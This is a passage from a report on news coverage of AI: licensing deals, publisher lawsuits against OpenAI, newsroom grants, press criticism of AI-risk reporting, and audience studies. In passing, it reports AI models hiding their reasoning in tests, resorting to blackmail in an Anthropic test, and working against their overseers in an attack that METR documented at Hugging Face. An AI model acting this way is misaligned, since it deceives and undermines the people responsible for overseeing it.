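| *Le Monde* and Prisa Media | OpenAI | March 2024 | Not disclosed |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | April 2024 | Not disclosed |
| News Corp (*The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*) | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million over five years |
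| *The Atlantic* and Vox Media (separate deals) | OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Condé Nast (*The New Yorker*, *Wired*) | OpenAI | August 2024 | Not disclosed |
| *The Washington Post* | OpenAI | April 2025 | Not disclosed |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The value of the News Corp deal, which *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists as the largest of its kind, includes credits as well as cash. *The Wall Street Journal* reported what Amazon pays the *Times*, but most publishers keep the price secret. Readers can therefore find out that a newspaper has a deal with OpenAI, but not how much money it would lose if the deal ended.

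The known sums are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's payments equal about half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion, and Amazon's equal about 1 percent of the *Times*'s. A struggling local newspaper would probably feel more pressure from such a payment, but most publishers in the announced deals are large. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) warns that smaller publishers struggle to earn money from their content. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 content licences by April 2026, many of them outside news.

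*Le Monde* passes a quarter of its licensing revenue on to its journalists. That seems fair, since they wrote the articles, but it also means a reporter who covers OpenAI earns a little money from the company.

### The publishers' lawsuits

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It alleged that they had trained AI models on millions of its articles without permission (The New Indian Express, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026) and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages almost word for word. The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, accused the companies of building "substitutive products without permission or payment" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) replied that the suit was "without merit", arguing that training on public web pages is fair use and that reproducing passages was a rare bug.

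Fair use is the American rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. The licensing deals are relevant to the market effect. If publishers can sell articles to AI companies, a company that copies without paying may deprive them of a sale, and OpenAI's contracts are evidence that this market exists. If the court rules that training is fair use, publishers will have less to sell, though AI companies might still pay for new articles or ones behind a paywall.

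Bauder (2024), in *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet also sued OpenAI in February 2024. A judge dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's case that November. The nonprofit behind *Mother Jones* sued too, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. The *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and six affiliated publishers make similar claims in Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026). A federal court in New York is handling the main cases together.

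In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) objected to an order to give the news publishers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the claims.

By late 2026, both sides were waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the question of fair use without a trial:

- **September:** The Trump administration backed the AI companies. It told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Microsoft asked for a ruling in its favour.
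- **October:** The publishers filed a 76-page reply. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argued that neither training nor looking up articles for users is fair use, and that they had never given implied permission for either.
- **November:** The judge had not ruled by 2 November. The publishers were claiming rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

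Meanwhile, newspapers brought new lawsuits. A large group of local and regional newspaper companies filed Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026) on 24 June 2026, and two metropolitan newspapers filed The Seattle Times and Newsday's *Complaint* (2026) in September.

A lawsuit is a conflict of interest too, since a newspaper suing OpenAI could benefit if the public saw the company as reckless. The *Times* routinely mentions its suit in articles about OpenAI, so readers can take this into account. The suit gives the newspaper less reason to promote fears of extinction, because its legal case depends on ChatGPT competing with newspapers, not on AI escaping control. The *Times* also has an interest on the other side, because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, pays it for articles.

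### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

AI companies donate to newsrooms as well as paying for articles. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) says OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and notes that Anthropic has not joined in.

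Much of the money goes through two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Tofel says both have been his consulting clients. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. Two months later, OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to the Lenfest programme, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

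The Lenfest grants pay for newsrooms to use AI rather than report on it. The programme began in 2024 with funding from OpenAI and Microsoft, and initially gave five news organisations $500,000 each to hire an AI fellow for two years. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) lists *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* among them. Both newspapers later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which is fairly good evidence that the grants did not buy their loyalty.

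Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, told Axios that the company supports such partnerships because "they demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". So OpenAI is paying for examples that fit the progress frame. A newsroom that took the money could still investigate the company, but its managers would be telling readers why AI is useful while its reporters asked whether it was dangerous.

Tofel does not want newsrooms to refuse the money. He thinks vetting donors for their politics or business practices makes a newsroom look as if it endorses the donors it accepts and could not fairly cover those it rejects.

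### Donors who pay for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, trains reporters for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine. It pays them $75,000 to $135,000, depending on experience and location, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Host newsrooms have included *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

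Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from donors concerned about catastrophic risk. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent. It manages the charitable giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent and the Future of Life Institute less than 1 percent. Manifund files Tarbell under advocacy and "AI safety fieldbuilding", which suggests that some people who track this money see journalism grants as part of the AI safety movement's work.

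Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell in 2025. He said that several of its reporters had contacted him for articles and that their work had fewer factual errors than he was used to. His knowledge of the subject makes his assessment useful, but he was also helping to fund reporters who use him as a source.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that National Public Radio (NPR) received $250,000 for a team that covers power and influence, and that *Machine Gods*, a show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. Tarbell's earlier grants for reporting projects ranged from $1,000 to $20,000.

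Tarbell says its donors have no say in its decisions and it has no say in newsrooms' decisions. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. These rules protect individual articles but can't make the choice of subject neutral. A newsroom that gains a reporter who covers only AI will publish more about AI, even if nobody tells that reporter what to write.

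The Pulitzer Center supports AI reporting with a different emphasis. Its first four groups of AI fellows, totalling 35 people, reported in 29 countries on subjects such as data centres, gig workers and welfare systems, according to *AI Accountability Network*. Fellows get up to $25,000 each for ten months. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the organisation accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The Pulitzer Center's funding could tilt coverage towards near-term harms, just as Tarbell's donors could tilt it towards extinction.

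### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had used legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then added a disclosure.

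The account of the complaint comes from Tani's report, and OpenAI declined to comment. The disclosure is easier to confirm, because the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also describes it. The Examiner does not mention that NBC added the disclosure later, so its readers could think it had been there from the start.

NBC had a small conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute gave Tarbell $150,000, a tiny part of its budget, but the story presented the institute as a target of OpenAI's pressure. NBC should have disclosed the connection when it published the story, though there is no sign that the connection made the story wrong. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding rather than the reporting.

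Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the organisation had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Tani disclosed that Semafor had also briefly hosted a fellow. He thought some of the fellows' work was newsworthy and noted that it included criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but he advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

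The Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. The review is the closest thing to a study of the fellows' work, but it gives no counts and does not compare them with other AI reporters. Most of its examples concern near-term harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and energy use. The Examiner treats these examples as evidence of the donors' influence because people worried about AI safety also care about those harms, but almost any critical article about AI would meet that standard.

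### An Anthropic investor and a *Times* essay

In November 2026, a similar dispute involved *The New York Times*. Earlier that year, Omidyar Network, a charity founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar, had given the writer Jasmine Sun $50,000 as a reporter in residence. On 17 November the *Times* announced it was hiring her to write about AI for its opinion section. The next day, as Anthropic set the price for its first public sale of shares, the newspaper published her essay on what Anthropic's employees believe. The essay did not mention that Omidyar Network owned Anthropic shares. The charity had bought them for $1.5 million in 2024, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened.

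These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report that retells a story from the partisan American website ZeroHedge. The report includes no reply from the *Times* and says there is no direct evidence that investors influenced the essay. Omidyar Network said its resident reporters have complete editorial autonomy. Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, said it had paid for a different article, about data centres, and that the article disclosed the payment.

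If the account is accurate, the *Times* should have told its readers, and one sentence would have been enough. Omidyar Network stood to gain millions of dollars from a successful share sale, and the essay discussed whether Anthropic would keep to its safety mission as a public company. But the lack of disclosure doesn't show that Sun was too kind to Anthropic, which readers can judge only from the essay itself.

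The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, criticised *The Guardian* over a series on AI and work that Omidyar Network had funded. The series carried a disclosure, but critics complained that it omitted the size of Omidyar's investment. *The Guardian* replied that it keeps a strict firewall between its sources of revenue and its editorial decisions. Disclosures vary widely in detail, and one that names a donor but not what the donor owns may omit the most important fact.

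### Has the money changed coverage?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing AI coverage at news organisations with and without licensing deals or grants. The available examples mostly count against the idea that this money simply buys silence. A year after signing with OpenAI, *The Atlantic* published Karen Hao's account of executives' distrust of Sam Altman. *The New Yorker* investigated him at length in April 2026, after its owner had also signed. Vox Media announced its deal about a week after Kelsey Piper's second article on OpenAI's exit agreements.

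These famous articles by well-known reporters would be hard for an editor to suppress. Any effect of a deal is more likely to show up in routine decisions, such as using a gentler headline or dropping a minor story, which would then not appear in any archive.

Some news organisations also have conflicting ties. *The Seattle Times* has received money from OpenAI and Microsoft, is suing both companies, and appears on Tarbell's list of partner newsrooms. *Time* has a deal with OpenAI and has hosted Tarbell fellows. Critics could predict different biases at these outlets depending on which payment they mention.

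A researcher could measure the effect of deals by comparing how coverage changed at outlets that signed with how it changed over the same months at similar outlets that did not:

effect = (after − before, with a deal) − (after − before, without a deal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of OpenAI stories that are mainly critical rises from 30 to 36 percent at outlets with deals and from 30 to 42 percent at the others. The estimated effect of the deals is the difference between the two increases, 6 − 12 = −6 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the outlets with deals would see that criticism rose, but not that it rose less than at the other outlets.

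Choosing a control group would be the hardest part. Publishers decide whether to sign, and those that sue OpenAI are a poor comparison because they have their own reason to be harsh. Publishers that signed later would be better, since they were also willing to deal with the company. A researcher could compare them with the early signers during the months before the later deals began. The researcher could also check each outlet's stories about AI companies that don't pay it. If a newspaper became gentler only towards OpenAI after signing, a general change in its tone could not explain the difference.

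The articles would need separate labels for criticism of OpenAI and for catastrophic risk. A deal might make an outlet less critical of the company but more willing to repeat its claims about how powerful AI will become, including frightening ones. Coders should not know which outlet published each article, and the researcher should remove news agency reports, which an outlet's own editors did not write.

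Detecting a change in coverage of catastrophic risk would take a large sample, because such coverage is rare. If 3 percent of AI articles mention the subject and a licensing deal lowers that to 2 percent, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 articles in each of four groups (before and after, with and without a deal) to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The number needed is higher in practice, because articles from the same newspaper resemble one another. Piper and Pearman collected tens of thousands of articles for their regional comparison, so a study of this size is realistic.

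The effect of fellowships would be easier to test. When several suitable newsrooms want the same fellow, Tarbell could choose one at random, and a researcher could then compare what those newsrooms publish about AI over the next nine months. The comparison should cover everything each newsroom publishes about AI, not just the fellow's articles, because the editor might otherwise have assigned many of those articles to someone else.

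## What press critics say is wrong with the coverage

Many critics find fault with news coverage of AI. The weight a critic's verdict deserves depends partly on which articles or broadcasts the critic examined. This section covers a checklist from September 2022 and a burst of articles from September to November 2026.

### A checklist from before ChatGPT

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published the most systematic criticism, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The checklist describes recurring faults and gives an example of each. They had read more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the list.

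Four of the pitfalls concern false comparisons between software and people, six concern exaggeration, and two concern sources with an interest in the product. Most of the other six concern limitations that a reporter leaves out, buries or attributes to "skeptics". In 2019, for example, CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as doctors. The research it covered had found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. Near the end of the article, CNN quoted an expert who said this was the real story.

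Kapoor and Narayanan do not say how they chose the articles or how often each pitfall occurred. Seven of their 18 examples come from a single *New York Times* article about homework-grading software, and none come from TechCrunch or VentureBeat. The list therefore shows that respected outlets make these mistakes, but not that the mistakes are typical.

The checklist mainly targets articles that promote AI, so it fits warnings less well. It still works for the Axios report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

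| Pitfall | What Axios published | Was it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to AI | Insiders' statements that some models had hidden their reasoning | Not if the tests found this |
| Hyperbole | A headline calling the models "too powerful to ever release" | Yes, since some insiders thought the problem was fixable |
| Treating company researchers as neutral | Claims from unnamed insiders, with replies from both companies | Partly, since readers can't tell what stake each source had |
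| Numbers without caveats | "Many employees", with no number | The list doesn't cover missing numbers |

The first pitfall includes describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon might. Such descriptions were usually exaggerated in 2022, but since the Hugging Face attack they can be accurate.

Kapoor and Narayanan also call it a "category error" to describe AI as an inscrutable black box, because this lets developers avoid responsibility. Their concern is sound, but a reporter can quote Dario Amodei's admission that researchers understand little of what happens inside their models and still hold Anthropic responsible for what it releases.

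Some questions for checking articles about AI products would work better on warnings of catastrophe if reporters reversed them. For example, an editor could ask whether an article mentions what might prevent the catastrophe, instead of whether it mentions a product's limitations.

### Do reporters repeat the industry's alarm?

Critics of this coverage often use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's inflated claims about its product's power. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the idea to an essay by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel made a similar complaint about academics in 2024, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He argued that those who denounce technological harms often study the latest hyped invention instead of technology that is already hurting people.

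To show that an article is criti-hype, a critic has to show both that the reporter repeated the company's claim and that the claim was inflated, because an article that repeats a company's claim may be accurate. Many of the critics of September 2026 focused instead on who benefits from the warnings.

The columnists who made this charge came from several political directions. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) calls the result a "viciously recursive AI hype cycle". Serazio's *Fortune* column, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), also connects the warnings to salesmanship.

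Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) criticizes the coverage from the right, accusing the broadcast anchors Savannah Guthrie, David Muir and Tom Llamas of leading the doomsday warnings. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis complains that news media treat the "self-serving heads of companies that make AI as experts". Downes (2026) quotes this complaint in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* and judges Jarvis's article "not wrong", though overstated, crude and too long.

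Karl Bode, who writes a newsletter on technology and the media, made one of the angriest attacks, dismissing the extinction claim as completely unsubstantiated. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says Jacob Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. But the posts that Ball and other writers quote are about "self-improving superintelligence" and don't mention awareness. Software could be dangerous without being aware of anything, so showing that it isn't sentient doesn't answer the warning.

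Ten days later, Bode wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everyone. They offered no evidence of sentience because the warnings didn't depend on it. There was evidence about loss of control. Anthropic's report on the blackmail test and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack both show models working against the interests of the people in charge of them. Neither report shows that AI could kill everyone, so Bode's complaint is much fairer when applied to claims about extinction.

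Bode also predicted that nothing would change, and that neither Congress nor anyone else would pass AI regulation in the public interest. His prediction had held up fairly well by the end of November, when Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact was still a proposal, though only two months had passed.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) directly accuses reporters of criti-hype. Jones says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. Four weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This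 is evidence that recursive self-improvement had begun, though not in full, since people were still involved.

Critics also made mistakes about Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report that he had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, "or at most a few months". The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), who himself rejects the extinction claim, corrected such attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He points out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, so calling him an entry-level employee was absurd.

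Bode and Jones take catastrophe more seriously than their headlines suggest. Bode thinks criminals or other bad actors could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid. Jones calls the existential threat "very real" and gives the example of rogue AI building bioweapons. Both would probably accept a news story about AI causing mass death if it explained how this could happen and didn't claim that everyone would die.

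### Did anyone ask where the numbers came from?

Jones makes the more specific charge that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". He means estimates such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. He does not name an interviewer or article as an example.

On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked why 10 percent was more reasonable than 1 percent or 50 percent. Hinton might have had a good answer, and viewers would have learned more from it than from hearing a second expert approve of the figure.

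Ball thinks most of the coverage assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Some reporters did better than these examples suggest. The Associated Press left Hubinger's figure out of its article on the resignation, so newspapers that printed the article didn't repeat it. CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, although Ball found the answer weak. Neither Ball nor Jones offers a count to show that reporters "seldom" asked for evidence. A researcher could produce one by collecting every September report that printed the 10 percent figure and recording whether it gave the time limit, the basis for the estimate or anyone else's estimate.

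### Does the press underplay the risk?

Detailed criticism that the coverage is too sceptical, rather than too credulous, is harder to find. Kelsey Piper comes closest, with her remark that other journalists treated OpenAI's ambitions as ordinary start-up talk. If they were wrong to do so, they missed the story because they were too sceptical.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks people are not alarmed enough. In his November 2026 video "Yes, you should panic about AI", he argues that progress is accelerating and that some of the people who predicted this expect AI to kill many or all of us with bioweapons within five years. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) objects that Bregman's proposed response, which includes calling elected representatives and protesting, is absurdly mild for such a threat. As Foster describes it, the video doesn't examine newspaper coverage.

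Headlines partly support the complaint that the press treats people who warn about AI risk as eccentrics. The Information called Coxon a "doomsayer", Gizmodo called him a "doomlord", and *Fortune* described the episode as an "AI doomer moment". Kapoor and Narayanan had criticised *The New York Times Magazine* for similarly presenting Bender's objections to language models as the view of "some skeptics" instead of answering them. "Skeptic" and "doomer" are applied to opposing sides, but in both cases readers learn what type of person is speaking before they learn the argument. But a nickname in a headline doesn't make the whole article dismissive, and *Fortune*'s piece compared three resignations in some detail.

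The complaint that the press gives the risk too little space has some support in the period before 2025, when only a small share of AI articles mentioned existential risk. It does not fit September 2026, when the subject stayed in the news for more than a week and Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News.

Émile Torres thinks reporters are missing a different danger. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that AI could wipe out our species even if it did exactly what its developers wanted, because many of them hope to replace humans with "posthuman" successors. Torres calls this outlook TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The article lists seven questions that every reporter on the subject should be able to answer, and cites recent appearances in *The New York Times* and other outlets by people from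 these movements.

Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, so the criticism draws on direct experience, but some of it is overstated. Torres says every major company in the race to superintelligence came directly out of TESCREAL, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's origins as a social network. Torres also says the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" essentially means anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia. Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which people can fear without wanting to become posthuman.

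Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. A reporter who hears "a 10 percent existential risk" and writes "a 10 percent chance of extinction" may therefore misstate what the source meant.

### Can readers judge for themselves?

In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in *The Irish Times*, Hugh Linehan (2026) complains that coverage of the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". He can make this complaint without deciding whether the danger is real. Three days earlier, the same newspaper had published O'Connell's column, which gave readers a definite answer.

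Other writers noticed the same confusion. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) says people who rarely talk about AI were asking how worried they should be. Marcus thinks the media too rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he speculated.

Linehan's criticism is fair for questions that had answers. Reporters could have told readers how long Coxon had worked in the industry, what METR found at Hugging Face and what surveys of researchers had asked. But nobody could have given readers a reliable probability of extinction, so an article that leaves that question open may be more accurate than one that answers it, provided it explains why experts disagree.

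### Reporters' replies, and what they could do differently

Few reporters seem to have answered the September critics directly, but some journalists had already accepted parts of the criticism. Vice admitted that its technology newsroom was "often fond" of criti-hype. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, who discussed the agency's AI guidelines with the Reuters Institute, said reporters should ask how well a tool performs, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. She also said they should be wary of how developers describe their tools.

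Sayash Kapoor, one of the checklist's two creators, wrote advice for journalists with an investigative reporter and a data journalist. The Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* praises some reporters for "amazing work" in holding companies accountable but says that many struggle to cover AI fairly and accurately. According to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane was harsher, telling the three writers that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer has said.

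Some improvements would take little time and should appeal to critics on every side. A reporter who prints a probability can say who gave it, which outcome and period it covers, and whether it comes from a calculation, a survey or personal judgement. For Hubinger's estimate, the passage might read (constructed):

*Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He did not say how he arrived at the figure. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave 5 or 10 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, without a ten-year limit.*

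Reporters can also separate what a source has seen from what the source predicts, and link to the test report or risk report behind a claim. When a model misbehaves in a test, they should say what the testers asked it to do and what other options it had.

Sceptics should face the same questions. If they say there is no evidence that AI could escape human control, they should have to explain what happened at Hugging Face. If they call the warnings a sales pitch, they should say which claim is false and what would show that it was true.

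## Experiments and surveys on what coverage does to audiences

In September 2026, Lennard and other columnists called talk of extinction a distraction, claiming in effect that stories about AI destroying humanity make people care less about the damage AI does now. Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi, had already tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which cites a 2023 version of it by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in *Scientific American*.

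The experiments and panel surveys on how coverage affects audiences date from 2023 to early 2026. Only opinion polls cover the warnings of September 2026.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

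Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines. Bold figures remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
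|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

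Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about 7 percent of the scale. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out a distraction effect in Britain.

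The article's main text gives no effect sizes for the headlines about immediate harms or benefits. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction, but rated both as about equally serious if they happened. The similar seriousness ratings are odd if participants took the existential risks literally, and they suggest that a scale ending at 10 is a poor way to compare harms like biased software with human extinction.

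This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. But critics such as Lennard are also concerned about what companies and governments do. A reader can become more worried about both extinction and fraud, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one has less time for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice that separate ratings do not, but the rankings are not among the article's main results.

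The experiment also can't show what months of coverage do, because the researchers showed participants the rewritten headlines once and collected their answers in the same session. In ordinary life, participants might have scrolled past the headlines, read a rebuttal the next day or forgotten the story within a week. The experiment couldn't test whether editors drop stories about bias to make room for stories about extinction, though the article counts from before 2025 give little sign of that.

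### Was there a moral panic about ChatGPT?

A moral panic is a short period of intense, mostly hostile public debate that exaggerates a threat. Theories of moral panic usually blame the news media, but few researchers have checked whether people who see more alarming coverage become more alarmed. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) checked this for ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They expected that in a panic, the press and the public would first come to see ChatGPT as important and then turn against it.

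Researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that Dutch newspapers and news sites published from January to October 2023. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times. After quality checks, the first round had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750.

To link the two sets of data, the researchers estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had probably seen:

exposure = sum over all outlets of (days a week the person uses the outlet × the outlet's ChatGPT articles in the previous four weeks)

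Suppose a hypothetical woman reads one newspaper six days a week and visits a news site two days a week. If the newspaper published 10 articles about ChatGPT and the site 20, her exposure is 6 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 100. The researchers took the logarithm of this figure to keep a few very heavy readers from dominating the results.

To estimate exposure to a positive or negative tone, they multiplied each outlet's part of the sum by the outlet's average tone, on a scale from −1 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). If the newspaper scored 0.2 and the site −0.3, the woman's total would be 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.3 = 0, so the good and bad news she saw would cancel out. A program had scored the tone of each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, and its scores agreed fairly well with a human reader's (alpha = 0.78).

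| Average answer | Jan/Feb 2023 | Mar/Apr | Jul/Aug | Sep/Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Size of its effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of that effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54 percent of people with fairly high news exposure would hear of it by the next survey round, compared with 45 percent of those with fairly low exposure. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and stories that presented it as powerful did not make people expect a larger effect on society.

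Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic. Coverage rose and then fell, and negative sentences became less common. The researchers also report that people came to expect a slightly smaller and more positive effect on society. But their model adjusts for each person's previous answer, so it can only measure change from the March/April round onwards. Between the first two rounds, people had on average moved the other way, towards expecting a larger and worse effect.

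That early change came around the time of the pause letter and looks a little like the start of a panic, but it was small and mostly disappeared by the summer. It may also reflect who was answering, because the researchers asked these questions only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, and many of them had only just learned of it.

The finding that tone had no effect is less secure than the finding on awareness. The researchers knew which outlets people usually read, but not which articles. If most Dutch outlets wrote about ChatGPT in a similar tone, the researchers would have had little difference in exposure to measure. Dubèl and colleagues point out that a study that finds no panic can't show what the press does during one. They also didn't measure fear of extinction, so their results bear only indirectly on catastrophic risk.

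They also suggest that a panic might still come, since earlier ones often concerned children. Events in 2025 give this some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late that August, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including a teenager's. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement. The public seems to have reacted more to a near-term harm than to warnings about human extinction, though a rise in searches is not a panic and concern about a real death may be proportionate.

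### Media habits and opinions of AI scientists

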